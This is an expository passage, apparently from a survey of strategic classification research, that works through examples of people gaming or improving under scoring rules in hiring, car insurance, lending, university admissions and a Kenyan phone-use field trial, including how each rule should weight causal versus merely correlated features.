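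This assumption affects where the company should set the bar. Suppose the company would require 20 units of open-source work if nobody responded to the rule, and applicants would do up to 5 more units to get the job. If open-source work is only a sign of skill, the best bar is 25, for the same reason that the school had to raise its bar for books. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that if the link between open-source work and skill still holds after applicants respond to the rule, the best bar lies somewhere from 20 to 25, because applicants who do more open-source work become more likely to be good engineers. They consider the assumption most plausible for features that represent real investments in skill "rather than mere signals". The company does not know whether open-source work is such a feature. If skill causes open-source work and not the reverse, the assumption is false, and the company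 will hire people who have not improved.

Whether open-source work causes skill may depend on what the work is. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) points out that people often change an observed feature by working on something unobserved, which may or may not affect the outcome. One applicant may add to her record by fixing difficult bugs, which teaches her a lot, while another corrects spelling mistakes in the documentation. If the filter counts accepted changes, both records look the same. The company would therefore have to find out what applicants do to build their records and how much effort each method takes.

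### Who decides what counts as gaming

Formally, gaming means only that the average outcome did not rise, but in ordinary speech the word also implies that someone did wrong. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the judgement usually reflects the interests of whoever runs the system.

Search engines treat a link from another website as a sign that a page is useful, much as a hiring filter treats open-source work as a sign of skill. In 2011 the New York Times reported that the retailer J.C. Penney had risen in Google's results with the help of links from irrelevant pages, and Google pushed the retailer's site down the rankings. *Rethinking Gaming* (Kozlowska, 2021) recounts the case in a summary of Malte Ziewitz's fieldwork among British consultants who help websites rank higher. Google publishes guidelines on good and bad techniques, but the consultants often have to use techniques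 that fall between the two. Kozlowska asks, for example, whether trading links is acceptable if paying for them is not, and whether the answer should be the same for a struggling small business as for a large retailer.

Burrell, Kahn and colleagues (2019), in *When Users Control the Algorithms*, collected 8,875 tweets that mentioned Twitter's algorithm and studied a sample of them closely. Some users urged others to post screenshots of tweets they disliked, because replying to or sharing the originals would help them spread. This deprived the platform of a signal it used to rank posts, but for a reason many people would accept. Burrell and colleagues treat such behaviour as a form of control over the algorithm, and argue that control can be legitimate even when it goes against the platform's interests. They also acknowledge that people use similar methods to organise harassment.

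The legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) make a related argument about credit scores and hiring in *The Algorithm Game*. They say gaming can give people some control over how others judge them, which is valuable in itself. But gaming often makes the decisions less accurate, and some groups are less able or willing to do it than others. Bambauer and Zarsky do not say which of these considerations should take priority.

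The principal's goal may itself be objectionable. In *Strategic Evaluation* (2023), Laufer, Levy and colleagues discuss American law schools that offer golf lessons to students who have never played. They imagine a law firm that invites applicants to a round of golf because it prefers people from wealthy families. A talented student from a poor family takes the lessons and gets the job. The lessons changed neither her background nor her legal ability, so this is gaming whether Y is the family wealth the firm wants or the ability that makes a good lawyer. Laufer and colleagues think her behaviour may still be justified, since it helps her get past an unfair test. They object that Miller and colleagues' distinction still puts the applicant under moral scrutiny and takes the evaluator's target as given.

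Even a company with a reasonable hiring goal can benefit when an applicant games its filter. An excellent engineer may have no open-source work to show because her current employer keeps all its code secret. If she spends a weekend making trivial corrections to public projects, she games the filter without becoming more skilled, but the company now interviews a good engineer it would otherwise have rejected.

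## Car insurance with an unmeasured driving style

Insurers often charge less to drivers who have taken a safety course. Careful people may be more likely to take the course, or the course may make people more careful. The insurer can't tell which from its records, but it can change its prices and see whether its customers have fewer accidents. Shavit and colleagues show how to find good prices this way, even when one cause of accidents is hidden from the insurer.

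In the main example, the insurer sees whether a customer owns a car, whether she drives a minivan and whether she has a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively she drives. A unit of the licence or of defensive driving makes her one point safer, meaning the insurer can expect to pay less for her accidents. Owning a car and driving a minivan have no effect, so the true effects, in the order listed, are (0, 0, 1, 1). A higher score brings a lower premium.

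### Side effects on driving style

The customer can take two actions, and each changes her driving style as well as a feature that the insurer sees.

| One unit of | Owns a car | Minivan | Motorcycle licence | Defensive driving | Total effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a car | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Learning to ride a motorcycle | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

In this example, someone with a new car drives carefully to protect it. Learning to ride a motorcycle teaches a driver how motorcyclists behave, but it also gives her a taste for thrills. Shavit and colleagues made up the numbers, and they treat every feature as a quantity that can change by any amount.

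Unlike diet in the heart example, defensive driving affects nothing this insurer scores, so customers have no reason to work on it directly. Their driving style changes only as a side effect of what they do to get a discount.

Suppose that a units of buying a car and b units of learning to ride cost ½(a² + b²), and that the customer maximises her score minus this cost. As in the earlier examples with quadratic costs, her effort on each action equals its contribution. If the insurer's weights on the three visible features are w₁, w₂ and w₃, then a = w₁ and b = w₃, so her safety changes by

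2w₁ − w₃

A weight of 1 on car ownership therefore makes her 2 points safer, although owning a car has no effect by itself. A weight of 1 on the licence makes her 1 point less safe, although the licence by itself makes her safer. A weight on minivans changes nothing, because neither action affects that feature.

The rule (0, 0, 1) sets each visible feature's weight to its true effect. An insurer that worked out these effects correctly and used them as its prices would have more accidents than if it had charged everyone the same.

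### The best rule the insurer can set

Customers respond more to larger discounts, so the insurer could increase safety without limit by scaling up its weights. Shavit and colleagues therefore restrict the weight vector to a length of at most 1. For a given length, 2w₁ − w₃ is largest when the weights are proportional to (2, 0, −1). At length 1, the best rule is (0.89, 0, −0.45), which makes customers √5 (about 2.24) points safer.

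Under this rule, the insurer charges more for a motorcycle licence, even though having one by itself makes drivers safer. In the model, customers put −0.45 units of effort into learning to ride, which we can read as giving up some of their motorcycling and becoming more careful. Someone who has never ridden a motorcycle can't do that. If only a tenth of customers ride, the best rule gains 2.002 points, barely more than the 2 points from rewarding car ownership alone.

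In general, the best weight on a feature is proportional to the total change in safety when the insurer rewards that feature alone, including the effects of everything else that changes when customers respond. In another example, a new car has a better safety rating but costs the insurer 10,000 more if it is damaged, so the right discount for a new car depends on both the rating and the extra cost.

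The insurer could also measure something that driving style affects. Suppose each unit of defensive driving improves a customer's no-claims record by 0.5, and the insurer scores customers on that record alone, with a weight of 1. Buying a car now contributes 1 to the score, learning to ride contributes −1, and working directly on defensive driving contributes 0.5. With the same kind of cost for each action, customers become 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 points safer. The record itself doesn't prevent accidents, but it gives customers a reason to work on a cause that the insurer can't see, as the blood tests did for diet.

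### Why past records favour minivans

An insurer that knows none of these effects might fit a regression to its past records. The result can be misleading if a cause is missing from the data, a problem called omitted-variable bias. *Strategic instrumental variable regression* (Harris, 2021) uses the example that people who eat more ice cream get more sunburn. Sunny weather causes both, but a regression that leaves out the weather makes ice cream look like a cause of sunburn.

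In the insurance example, the unmeasured cause is defensive driving. Many minivan drivers are parents who worry about their children, so they drive more carefully than average. Suppose that in past records each unit of the minivan feature is associated with 0.5 more units of defensive driving, and that the other visible features are unrelated to each other, to minivans and to driving style. The regression then gives weights of (0, 0.5, 1). The minivan weight is the effect of defensive driving, 1, multiplied by the 0.5 units.

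These are the best weights the insurer can choose for predicting accidents among people who don't know the rule. They cause problems when people respond to the rule. A customer who learns to ride for the discount gains a point on her score but becomes a point less safe. If she could also buy a minivan without changing how she drives, she would, and minivans would become a worse sign of careful driving.

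### Three aims that conflict

Shavit and colleagues distinguish three aims an insurer might have: making its customers as safe as possible, giving them scores that match how safe they are, and finding weights that equal the true effects of the visible features. Knowing the true effects helps an insurer that expects its customers to change in unpredictable ways or wants to plan other measures against accidents.

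The table lists the best rule for each aim, along with the rule from past records. The figures are for the case where half of the customers respond, each visible feature has a variance of 1, and the insurer sets the base premium so that scores are right on average. The last column gives the average squared error, excluding the part that no choice of weights can remove.

| Rule | Weights | Change in safety of those who respond | Squared error |
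|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | (0, 0, 1) | −1 | 1.25 |
| Past records | (0, 0.5, 1) | −1 | 1.00 |
| Most accurate scores | (0.24, 0.5, 0.64) | −0.16 | 0.29 |
| Safest customers | (0.89, 0, −0.45) | 2.24 | 3.53 |

The error comes partly from misjudging how customers differed before they responded and partly from misjudging how much their response changed their safety. The rule from past records has none of the first error, but it gives an extra point to people who have become a point less safe. The most accurate rule has some of the first error in order to avoid most of the second. The rule for the safest customers has the largest error, mainly because it overcharges people who already had a motorcycle licence and undercharges those who already owned a car.

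If everyone responded the same way, the insurer could remove the second error just by raising the base premium. The rule from past records would then predict accidents as well as before, even though every customer had become a point less safe. Accurate scores are therefore not evidence that a rule has good effects.

Finding the most accurate rule is harder than ordinary regression because the weights also change what customers do. The squared error can have several local minima, and a search may stop at the wrong one. Shavit and colleagues avoid this by counting the error from customers' responses only when the score overestimates the improvement in safety. This simplified problem is convex, and it has the same solution as the original if the rule from past records overestimates the improvement, as it does here. The same method can find compromises between accuracy and safety.

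The conflict would be milder if the insurer could see driving style. Using the true effects as weights would then predict accurately and recover those effects, but it wouldn't always improve safety the most, although Shavit and colleagues say it serves all three aims. Suppose two visible features each add one point of safety per unit, and a unit of effort changes the first by 1 and the second by 2. Equal weights of length 1, which are proportional to the true effects, gain 3.54 points. Weights of the same length in the proportion 1 to 4 gain 4.12, because they direct more effort to the feature that is easier to change.

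### Finding the safest rule by testing

The insurer can find the rule that makes customers safest by trying a few rules and counting accidents. It first charges everyone the same and records their average safety. Then it rewards one visible feature at a time, with a weight of 1, and records how much the average changes. This takes four rounds with three visible features, and d + 1 rounds with d features.

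In the example, the insurer would measure changes of 2, 0 and −1. These are the best weights once scaled to length 1. The insurer doesn't need to know which actions customers can take, or even that driving style matters. No test depends on the result of another, so the insurer can run all four at once on separate groups of customers.

Miller and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only to observational data, and publishing a new rule is an experiment. The insurer also learns less than the full causal graph. It finds that rewarding car ownership makes customers 2 points safer. It doesn't learn whether the car or the driving style is responsible, but it can choose the safest rule without knowing that.

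The method tolerates small errors. If the insurer measures 1.8 and −1.2 instead of 2 and −1, its rule still gains 2.22 points out of a possible 2.24. If only half of the customers respond, the measured changes are half as large, but their proportions stay the same. But accidents are rare and their costs vary a lot. If one customer's result has a standard deviation of 10 points, the insurer needs about 20,000 customers in each group to measure a change with a standard error of 0.1.

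The method also assumes that the effects of separate rewards add up. This holds for quadratic costs but can fail for linear ones. Suppose customers have a fixed budget of effort, and a driving course takes three times as much effort per unit as a parking sensor. Rewarding only the sensor makes customers 2 points safer, and rewarding only the course makes them 3 points safer, so the insurer would set weights in the proportion 2 to 3. With these weights, the sensor earns twice as much reward per unit of effort as the course, so everyone buys a sensor and nobody takes the course. Customers become 2 points safer, one point less than if the insurer had rewarded only the course.

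### What the tests cost

Some customers face bad rules during the tests. The group that gets a discount for a motorcycle licence becomes less safe, and some of its members may be hurt in accidents they would otherwise have avoided. An insurer that charges everyone the same would also lose its safest customers to competitors with better prices.

The insurer can reduce these costs by making small changes to its current rule instead of starting from a flat premium. But if the changes are a tenth as large, so are the effects, and the insurer needs a hundred times as many customers to measure them with the same relative precision.

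The insurer also has to wait to see who has accidents before it can compare the groups. Shavit and colleagues think their methods suit outcomes that arrive quickly, such as whether someone repays a short-term loan, better than success over a whole career. They also assume that new people arrive in every round, but a customer who learned to ride under last year's rule still knows how this year, so her behaviour reflects both rules.

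Shavit and colleagues did not test this theory on real customers. Podimata writes in the 2025 survey that the field still has to find a concrete domain in which to apply its results.

### When people cannot change the hidden cause

When people can't change a hidden cause, such as the family they grew up in, a principal can still recover the true effects of the visible features. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2022) shows this for university admissions. A student's background affects her school grades, her score on the SAT admissions test and her grades at university. A regression that leaves out background will therefore give wrong estimates of how school grades and SAT scores affect university grades.

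They treat the published rule as an instrumental variable, something that changes the features but affects the outcome only through them. The university varies its weights at random, so the weights are unrelated to any applicant's background. Suppose raising the weight on school grades by one unit raises applicants' average school grade by 0.4 and their average university grade by 0.2. One extra point at school must then raise the university grade by 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 points. With several features, the university runs one regression of the features on the weights and another of the outcomes on the weights, and combines the two.

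Harris and colleagues tested this on artificial data modelled on the records of 1,000 students. In the simulation, each point of school grades added 0.5 points to university grades, and the SAT had no effect. Applicants from advantaged backgrounds began with higher school grades and SAT scores, and also did better at university for other reasons. Ordinary regression gave the wrong estimate that 100 more points on the SAT added about 0.05 points to a student's university grades. The instrumental variable estimates approached the true values over 5,000 rounds of one applicant each.

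A university may not want to judge applicants by random weights, since two identical applicants could get different scores. It can keep the variations small, but then it needs more applicants. If it has changed its rule before, it may also be able to use old records, provided the changes did not depend on who was applying.

The method does not recover the true effects here, because the rule affects safety through driving style as well as through the visible features. It would estimate that owning a car makes customers 2 points safer and that a motorcycle licence makes them 1 point less safe, when the true effects on safety are 0 and +1. Using these estimates as the rule's weights would still make customers as safe as possible. Harris and colleagues point out that nobody can, in general, recover the true effects if people can change a hidden cause. If a hidden feature always equals a visible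 one, an effect of 1 from each looks exactly like an effect of 2 from the visible one alone.

The same problem could arise in admissions. A student who works harder at school to get into university may develop better study habits, which the university doesn't see and which help her later. The method would then attribute the effect of her habits to her grades.

There is also a selection problem, because a university sees later grades only for the students it admits. Changing its weights changes who gets in, so a rise in average grades may just mean that it admitted stronger students. *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* (Vo, Aadil and colleagues, 2023) shows that the instrumental variable method fails in this case. An insurer has a similar problem, since it sees accidents only for people who buy its policies, and a discount for car owners attracts more car owners.

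Their solution applies to a university that admits applicants by rank. The university compares rounds in which all its weights differ by the same factor, such as (1, 2) and (2, 4). Applicants work harder under the larger weights, but if they all respond equally, their ranking stays the same. The university then admits the same kinds of applicants in both rounds, so any change in their average grades comes from the extra work. If several universities compete for the same students, they all have to scale their weights in the same rounds, and Vo and colleagues think a regulator would have to arrange this.

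### Learning by retraining

Many organisations already update their rules as new data come in, without planning experiments. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, show that these updates can be enough to find the causes of an outcome. They imagine a university in whose records both school grades and the car a student's parents drive to the open day predict success. If the university rewards expensive cars, families will rent them. The students who arrive in rented cars do no better than before, so the next regression gives cars less weight.

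Suppose the two features, grades and cars, always have the same value in the old records, and only grades matter. Any two weights that add up to 1 then fit the records perfectly. Once some families rent a better car with no improvement in grades, only a weight of 1 on grades and 0 on cars still fits.

This works only for features that people have tried to change, and retraining may never give them a reason to try some features. Suppose two features have true effects of 1 and 2, and the first rule gives more weight to the one with effect 1. If both are equally easy to change and each applicant changes only one, everyone works on the feature with effect 1. The university can learn that feature's effect from the new data, but it learns nothing about the other's. If it then picks the smallest weights that fit, it gives the other feature a weight of 0, so nobody ever works on it, even though its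 effect is larger.

Bechavod and colleagues solve this by giving large weights to features that nobody has changed yet. They prefer retraining to testing one feature at a time because a bank, for example, would not want to ignore most of what it knows about a borrower for the sake of an experiment. But putting a large weight on an untested feature is also an experiment, and it can lead to bad decisions while it lasts.

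The result also requires that the principal sees every cause and that each action changes only one feature. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (Yan, Gupta and Lipton, 2023) relaxes the second requirement. It uses people's responses to work out an unknown causal graph among observed features, then chooses a rule that balances accuracy against improvement.

The insurance example meets neither requirement, and retraining does badly there. Suppose the insurer starts with the weights from past records, (0, 0.5, 1), and fits a new regression to each year's data. Suppose also that half of its new customers respond each year. The customers who learn to ride become less safe, so the weight on the licence falls, but it settles at about 0.75. Each year, the customers who respond become about 0.75 points less safe. The weight on car ownership stays at 0, so nobody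 buys a car for the discount, and the insurer never finds out that such a discount would have made its customers safer.

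## Loan decisions based only on causes of repayment

Weighting each visible feature by its true effect made the insurer's customers less safe, because their responses also changed how they drove. A lender doesn't have this problem if its customers cannot change the hidden cause. In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, António Góis, Sophia Günlük and colleagues show when such a lender does best to score only the causes of repayment, leaving out even other features that predict it well.

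In their example, a bank sees applicants' income and education. Income affects whether they repay. Education predicts repayment in the bank's records only because people from better-off backgrounds tend to have more education and also repay more reliably. The bank cannot see an applicant's background, and the applicant cannot change it. An applicant who gets more education to improve her score does not become more likely to repay.

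### Incomes at which background decides

Góis and colleagues give a numerical example in which half of the applicants have a better-off background. Income is spread evenly from −1 to 1 in both halves. Applicants in the better-off half repay if their income is at least −0.5, and the others repay if theirs is at least 0. Education is spread evenly from 0 to 2 in the better-off half and from −1 to 1 in the other.

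The bank cannot tell from income alone whether an applicant with income between −0.5 and 0 will repay. If nobody responds to the rule, education helps the bank decide these cases. Using an income cutoff of 0 wrongly rejects 12.5% of all applicants. With the best weighted sum, the bank approves people if income + 0.224 × education is at least −0.138, and it is wrong about 7.7% of all applicants.

Suppose that a loan is worth 0.5 to every applicant, and that raising either feature by one unit costs 1. Under the income rule, everyone with an income between −0.5 and 0, whatever their background, raises it to 0 and then repays. For applicants below −0.5, reaching 0 would cost more than the loan is worth. None of them would have repaid, so the bank makes no mistakes.

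| Share of all applicants | Income only | Income and education |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions if nobody responds | 12.5% | 7.7% |
| Approved after people respond | 75% | 87% |
| Approved and repay | 75% | 71% |
| Approved and default | 0% | 16% |

Nobody in this example studies to get a loan, because a unit of income adds 1 to the score and a unit of education adds only 0.224. The defaults happen because education lowers the income an applicant needs to get the loan. Someone without a better-off background whose education is 1 can stop raising her income at −0.36 and still get the loan, but she needs an income of 0 to repay it. If education took less effort to change, applicants would also waste effort on it.

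### The zero-error theorem

The general theorem covers several causes of repayment and any number of background factors. It assumes that more of a cause never makes repayment less likely, that small changes in a cause have small effects, and that the effort a change takes equals the distance moved. It also assumes that every applicant whose outcome depends on her background can, by moving no more than some fixed distance, reach a point where she would repay whatever her background.

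The bank sets its approval threshold at the upper edge of the region where background matters. Applicants already above the edge repay, and the bank approves them. Applicants inside the region move up to the edge and are then certain to repay. Those below the region either stay there, and the bank correctly rejects them, or also move up to the edge and repay. This works if applicants are willing to put in enough effort to cross the widest part of the region, which is 0.5 wide in the example.

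If a bank scores income, the same bar also works when a loan is worth more to applicants than the bank expected, because the extra applicants who raise their income to 0 would also repay. In the school example, by contrast, a bar of 249 books was right only for families willing to buy 99 books. If some would buy 150, the school would admit families it didn't want.

If a loan is worth less than 0.5, some applicants in the region cannot reach the bar. Góis and colleagues find that the best rule still gives education some weight if a loan is worth less than 1/3, and none if it is worth more. At a value of 0.2, the best rule that uses education misclassifies 6.3% of applicants, and the income rule misclassifies 7.5%. At 1/3, both misclassify 4.2%, and the best weight on education drops abruptly from 0.17 to 0.

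Even when the classifier makes no errors, some effort is unnecessary, because half of the applicants who raise their income to reach the threshold have a better-off background and would have repaid anyway. The theorem also requires an income above which nobody defaults. Few real banks could find one in their records, since people at any income can lose their job or fall ill.

### When people can default at any income

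Góis and colleagues therefore also study the case where repayment is partly a matter of chance. They measure error by cross-entropy. If the bank predicts repayment with probability p, its loss is −ln p if the borrower repays and −ln(1 − p) if she defaults, so a confident mistake counts heavily. They divide the loss after people respond into three parts:

- incomplete information, the loss from not knowing the applicant's background
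- transfer error, the loss from using a rule that fitted people before they responded
- the randomness that would remain even if the bank knew both income and background

A bank that scores only income has no transfer error, because the chance of repayment at a given income stays the same. It loses some information by ignoring education, but this adds no more to its loss than the entropy of the background factor, which is at most 0.69 if there are two kinds of background.

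A bank that also uses education has better information, but its transfer error has no upper limit. Suppose it lends only to applicants it predicts are at least 99% likely to repay. Applicants reach this threshold by getting more education, but only half of them repay. The average log loss on these applicants is 2.31, compared with 0.69 if the bank had predicted 50% for everyone. If the bank requires 99.9%, the loss rises to 3.45. The increase partly reflects the choice of measure, since a default costs the bank the same amount whether it predicted 99% or 99.9%.

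The claim of zero transfer error also depends on income being unrelated to background, which is unlikely in practice. Suppose that at a certain income, people from better-off backgrounds repay 90% of the time and others 60%. If 80% of those who have always earned this much are from better-off backgrounds, but only 40% of those who have just reached it are, the first group repays 84% of the time and the second 72%. A rule that scores applicants only on income would overestimate how often the second group repays.

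*Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) states this independence as a condition. It divides features similarly, into observed causes, observed features that are only correlated with the outcome, and unobserved causes. If a bank scores only observed causes and these are independent of the unobserved ones, people's responses change how many applicants have each income but not how likely applicants with that income are to repay, which is called covariate shift. If the bank scores a feature that is only correlated with repayment, the chance of repayment at each level of that feature also changes, because people who started at different levels end up at the same one.

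Covariate shift is easier to handle but can still cause mistakes. Applicants may move to incomes that were rare in the old records, where the bank has little evidence about repayment. With a correlated feature, the bank can work out the new chances of repayment without collecting more data if it knows the original population and how people respond.

### What the simulations found

A bank cannot observe whether the same applicant would have repaid at a different income, so Góis and colleagues simulated applicants. They created three datasets of 20,000 people with normally distributed incomes, a hidden background factor and an education level that depended on that factor. They tried many weighted sums of income and education as lending rules and kept the one that made the fewest errors after applicants responded to it. As applicants became willing to make more effort, the best weight on education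 fell to zero. When applicants made more effort than the bank had planned for, a rule that used education became less accurate, but a rule that used only income did not.

In another set of simulations, both rules were trained on people who had not yet responded to them, and the difficulty of changing each feature was varied. When education was much easier to change than income, the rule that used education did far worse than the one that didn't. When income was much easier to change, applicants mostly left their education unchanged, and the rule that used it did slightly better.

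They found the same patterns with real incomes from a public credit dataset, but they still had to simulate background and repayment. The correlated feature in this version was age, which the simulated applicants could change with effort.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld compared methods on records of card transactions and of social-network users, some of them spammers. They trained models on these records to stand in for the true causes, then simulated ten rounds of responses and retraining. The card data had 6 observed causes and 16 hidden ones, and the spam data had 3 and 12. The table gives the accuracy of two methods that differ only in whether they use all observed features or just the observed causes.

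| Cost of changing features | Card fraud, causes only | Card fraud, all features | Spam, causes only | Spam, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the standard | 60.8% | 69.6% | 74.9% | 72.9% |
| Standard | 63.6% | 71.6% | 79.1% | 78.7% |
| Twice the standard | 64.9% | 73.6% | 81.7% | 82.6% |
| Four times the standard | 66.6% | 74.8% | 83.6% | 84.8% |

In the card data, leaving out the correlated features lowered accuracy by about 8 points at every cost level. In the spam data, it raised accuracy slightly when the cost of changing features was low and lowered it slightly when the cost was high, much as in the loan example. Neither method anticipates how people will respond, so the table does not test a rule like the income rule, which sets its threshold to account for the response. Horowitz and Rosenfeld's recommended method anticipates responses and uses all the features. At the standard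 cost, it reached 87.8% accuracy on card fraud and 92.7% on spam.

The spam experiment also shows how scoring a cause can make outcomes worse. Horowitz and Rosenfeld altered one cause so that increasing it helped up to a point and did harm beyond that. A method that anticipated users' responses but assumed they could not affect outcomes pushed users past that point, and 7.2% of them went from a good outcome to a bad one. The method's predicted accuracy was 91.2%, but its actual accuracy was 84.0%. The zero-error theorem excludes such cases by assuming that more of a cause never hurts.

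### Whether borrowers gain

Fewer applicants get a loan under the income rule, so those who care only about approval are worse off. In the loan example, their average gain after costs falls from 0.37 to 0.31. But Góis and colleagues point out that a borrower who defaults may later lose her home, and they subtract a further loss for each default.

Replacing the rule that uses education with the income rule prevents defaults by 16.2% of applicants. Of these, 10.1% raise their income further and repay, and the bank rejects the other 6.1%. The approval rate falls by 12.3 percentage points, which costs applicants 0.0615 on average, and their effort costs rise by 0.001. They are therefore better off on average if the loss from a default is more than 0.0625/0.162, or about 0.39. (Góis and colleagues give an upper limit of 0.43, because they slightly understate the cost of effort under the rule with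 education.)

This is less than the 0.5 that a loan is worth. Borrowers as a group can therefore prefer the income rule even when each of them would rather default on a loan than not get one. But some individuals lose, including about 6.4% of applicants, who would have got a loan and repaid it under the old rule but can't get one under the income rule. All of them have a better-off background and an income below −0.5, so they could have repaid after a modest rise in income but can't reach the income the new rule requires.

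Horowitz and Rosenfeld's experiments show a similar short-run loss. Their most accurate method on card fraud improved outcomes for a net 12% of users, but average welfare was −0.65 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.25 under a method that ignored users' responses. Their welfare measure counts approval as a gain and effort as a loss, but does not include the benefit of a better outcome.

### Assuming that every scored feature is a cause

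A bank that doesn't know which features cause repayment could assume, as Shrivastava and colleagues do, that the past relationship between features and outcomes still holds after people change their features, but in the loan example this can be badly wrong. Suppose an applicant with an income of −0.25 raises her education from −0.5 to 1.5. In the records, nobody with her old features repaid and everybody with her new ones did. The assumption therefore implies that she is now certain to repay, but her background hasn't changed and she will default.

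When the assumption holds, using it can help a lot. Shrivastava and colleagues tested their method on five datasets, and it had the lowest error rate on four of them. On data about home-equity loans, its error rate was 22.0%, compared with 32.5% for a method that treated all responses as gaming and 38.9% for one that ignored responses. But they drew people's new outcomes from the link they had estimated in the old data, so the experiments could not test whether real responses would break that link.

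They also prove that if a bank accepts the assumption but cannot estimate the link well, treating every response as gaming is never worse than ignoring responses. The bank then just sets a higher bar than it needs to.

### When borrowers can change the hidden cause

The case for scoring only causes is weaker if borrowers can change what the bank cannot see. In the experiment with real incomes, Góis and colleagues suggest that the hidden factor might be whether an applicant has a savings account. Unlike her family background, this is something she can change by opening an account and starting to save.

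Suppose each unit of effort on saving raises a borrower's likelihood of repaying by one point on some scale and improves her record of paying bills on time by 0.8. The record itself has no effect on repayment. She can also improve the record directly, by borrowing from a friend whenever a bill is due. Each kind of effort lowers her payoff by half its square, and the bank gives the record a weight of 1 in its score.

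Her effort on each activity equals its contribution, so she puts 0.8 units into saving and 1 unit into borrowing from friends. Her saving improves repayment by 0.8 points. If the bank drops the record because it is not a cause of repayment, and saving affects nothing else the bank scores, she has no reason to save and the improvement disappears. For the same reason, a hiring filter that rewarded open-source work could lead applicants to practise, and the best car-insurance rule rewarded car ownership.

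Keeping the record makes the bank's scores less accurate. The record improves by 1.64 but repayment by only 0.8, so the bank has to allow for the difference. Under linear cost, the borrower would save only if a unit of saving cost less than 80% as much as a unit of direct effort on the record.

A hidden cause can also affect repayment through something that the bank already scores. Suppose a training course raises income by 0.3 per unit and affects repayment only through income. If income has its true weight, the course adds as much to the score as it adds to repayment, even though the bank never asks about it. In general, if every effect on the outcome passes through the scored causes, and each has its true weight, any effort changes the score by as much as it changes the outcome. In the heart example, the medical markers are themselves causes of heart disease, so a doctor who scored only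 causes would still include them. Patients would therefore keep the incentive to change their habits that Efthymiou and colleagues describe.

At the other extreme, people can change the observed feature only by changing the hidden cause. Somerstep, Sun and Ritov (2024), in *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets*, study employers who cannot see skill but can give applicants a test. Skill improves the test score, and workers have no other way to raise it. The share of workers who become skilled is

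G(w × [chance that a skilled worker passes − chance that an unskilled worker passes])

where w is the wage and G(c) is the share of workers who can become skilled at a cost of c or less.

Suppose the wage is 1, the cost of becoming skilled varies evenly from 0 to 0.5, and an employer's pass mark lets through 75% of skilled workers and 50% of unskilled ones. Becoming skilled then raises a worker's expected wage by 0.25, so the half of workers whose cost is below 0.25 become skilled. If the employer ignores the test because it does not cause skill, both kinds of worker have the same chance of getting the job, so nobody becomes skilled. The same happens if the pass mark is so low that everyone passes or so high that nobody does.

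Somerstep and colleagues show that, in this simple model, employers who anticipate workers' responses do better than those who only react to them, and more workers become skilled. In their simulations of a larger labour market, however, employers who anticipated responses reduced workers' total welfare.

The best policy for a lender or employer therefore depends on why the proxy predicts the outcome and how people can change it.

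| Why the proxy predicts the outcome | How people can raise the proxy | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden factor they cannot change | Easily, with no effect on the outcome | Score only causes |
| A hidden factor they cannot change | Only at great cost | Use the proxy for accuracy |
| A hidden cause they can change | Only by working on that cause | Score the proxy |
| A hidden cause they can change | By working on that cause or directly | Score the proxy if working on the cause is cheap enough |
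| A cause that works only through scored causes | Either way | Score only causes |

Education could belong in several of these rows. A certificate that anyone can buy online fits the first, while a course that leads to a better-paid job fits the last. If a bank records only an applicant's years of education, it cannot tell whether she bought the certificate or took the course.

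## Field trials that paid people by observed results

Field trials can show how people raise a proxy, because researchers can pay them for an observed result and see what they change. In theory, whether people work on the causes of that result depends on how hard the causes are to change and whether people know what those causes are. In a trial with phone users in Kenya, nobody could change the cause in time. In trials in the United States and India, pupils could study harder, but they may not have known how much it would help.

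### Phone users paid to resemble high earners

Many lenders in Kenya score loan applicants by how they use their phones. In 2018, about 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. The loans averaged only about $5, but some people still gamed the scores. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a scam artist had used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rule, taken $30,000 in a day and vanished.

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight imitated these lenders with an app that 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi installed. The app recorded over 1,000 measures of phone use, including calls, texts and battery level. Financial regulations prevented the team from making real loans, so it paid people for using their phones like a certain type of person. For example, one weekly challenge offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to anyone whose phone use looked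 like a high earner's.

Income affects how people use their phones. In this sample, people with higher incomes made more calls and sent fewer texts. But hardly anyone can find a much better job within a week, and the team had recorded incomes before the challenge began, so whatever participants did to look richer was gaming. The team had also recorded the other targets, such as intelligence and marital status, in advance, so trying to change those predictions was gaming too.

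### Measuring what each behaviour costs to change

The team paid for single behaviours before it paid for resemblance, to find out how hard each behaviour was to change. In control weeks, participants got the same payment whatever they did, so the team could see how they behaved naturally. In other weeks, the app offered each participant a randomly chosen amount for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call.

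The team assumed a quadratic cost of ½ca² for changing a behaviour by a units. As in the earlier examples, a participant's best change is the payment per unit divided by c, so the team could calculate c from how strongly people responded. The table gives some of the estimates, with the response they imply for an average participant. One shilling was worth about one US cent.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost c | Extra actions a week at 1 cent each |
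|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| A call with someone not in one's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Getting a text from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts were much easier to change than calls, presumably because they are cheap to send. The assumption of quadratic costs held up fairly well, since behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the payment, although people responded less to penalties than to rewards. Someone at the 90th percentile of ease found it about twice as easy to change their phone use as someone at the 10th.

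An online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) lists all 64 behaviours. The estimated cost of changing some of them, such as spending time near the study office, is in the billions. The estimation method pulls weak responses towards zero, so such figures probably mean that the team detected no response, not that people were unable to change.

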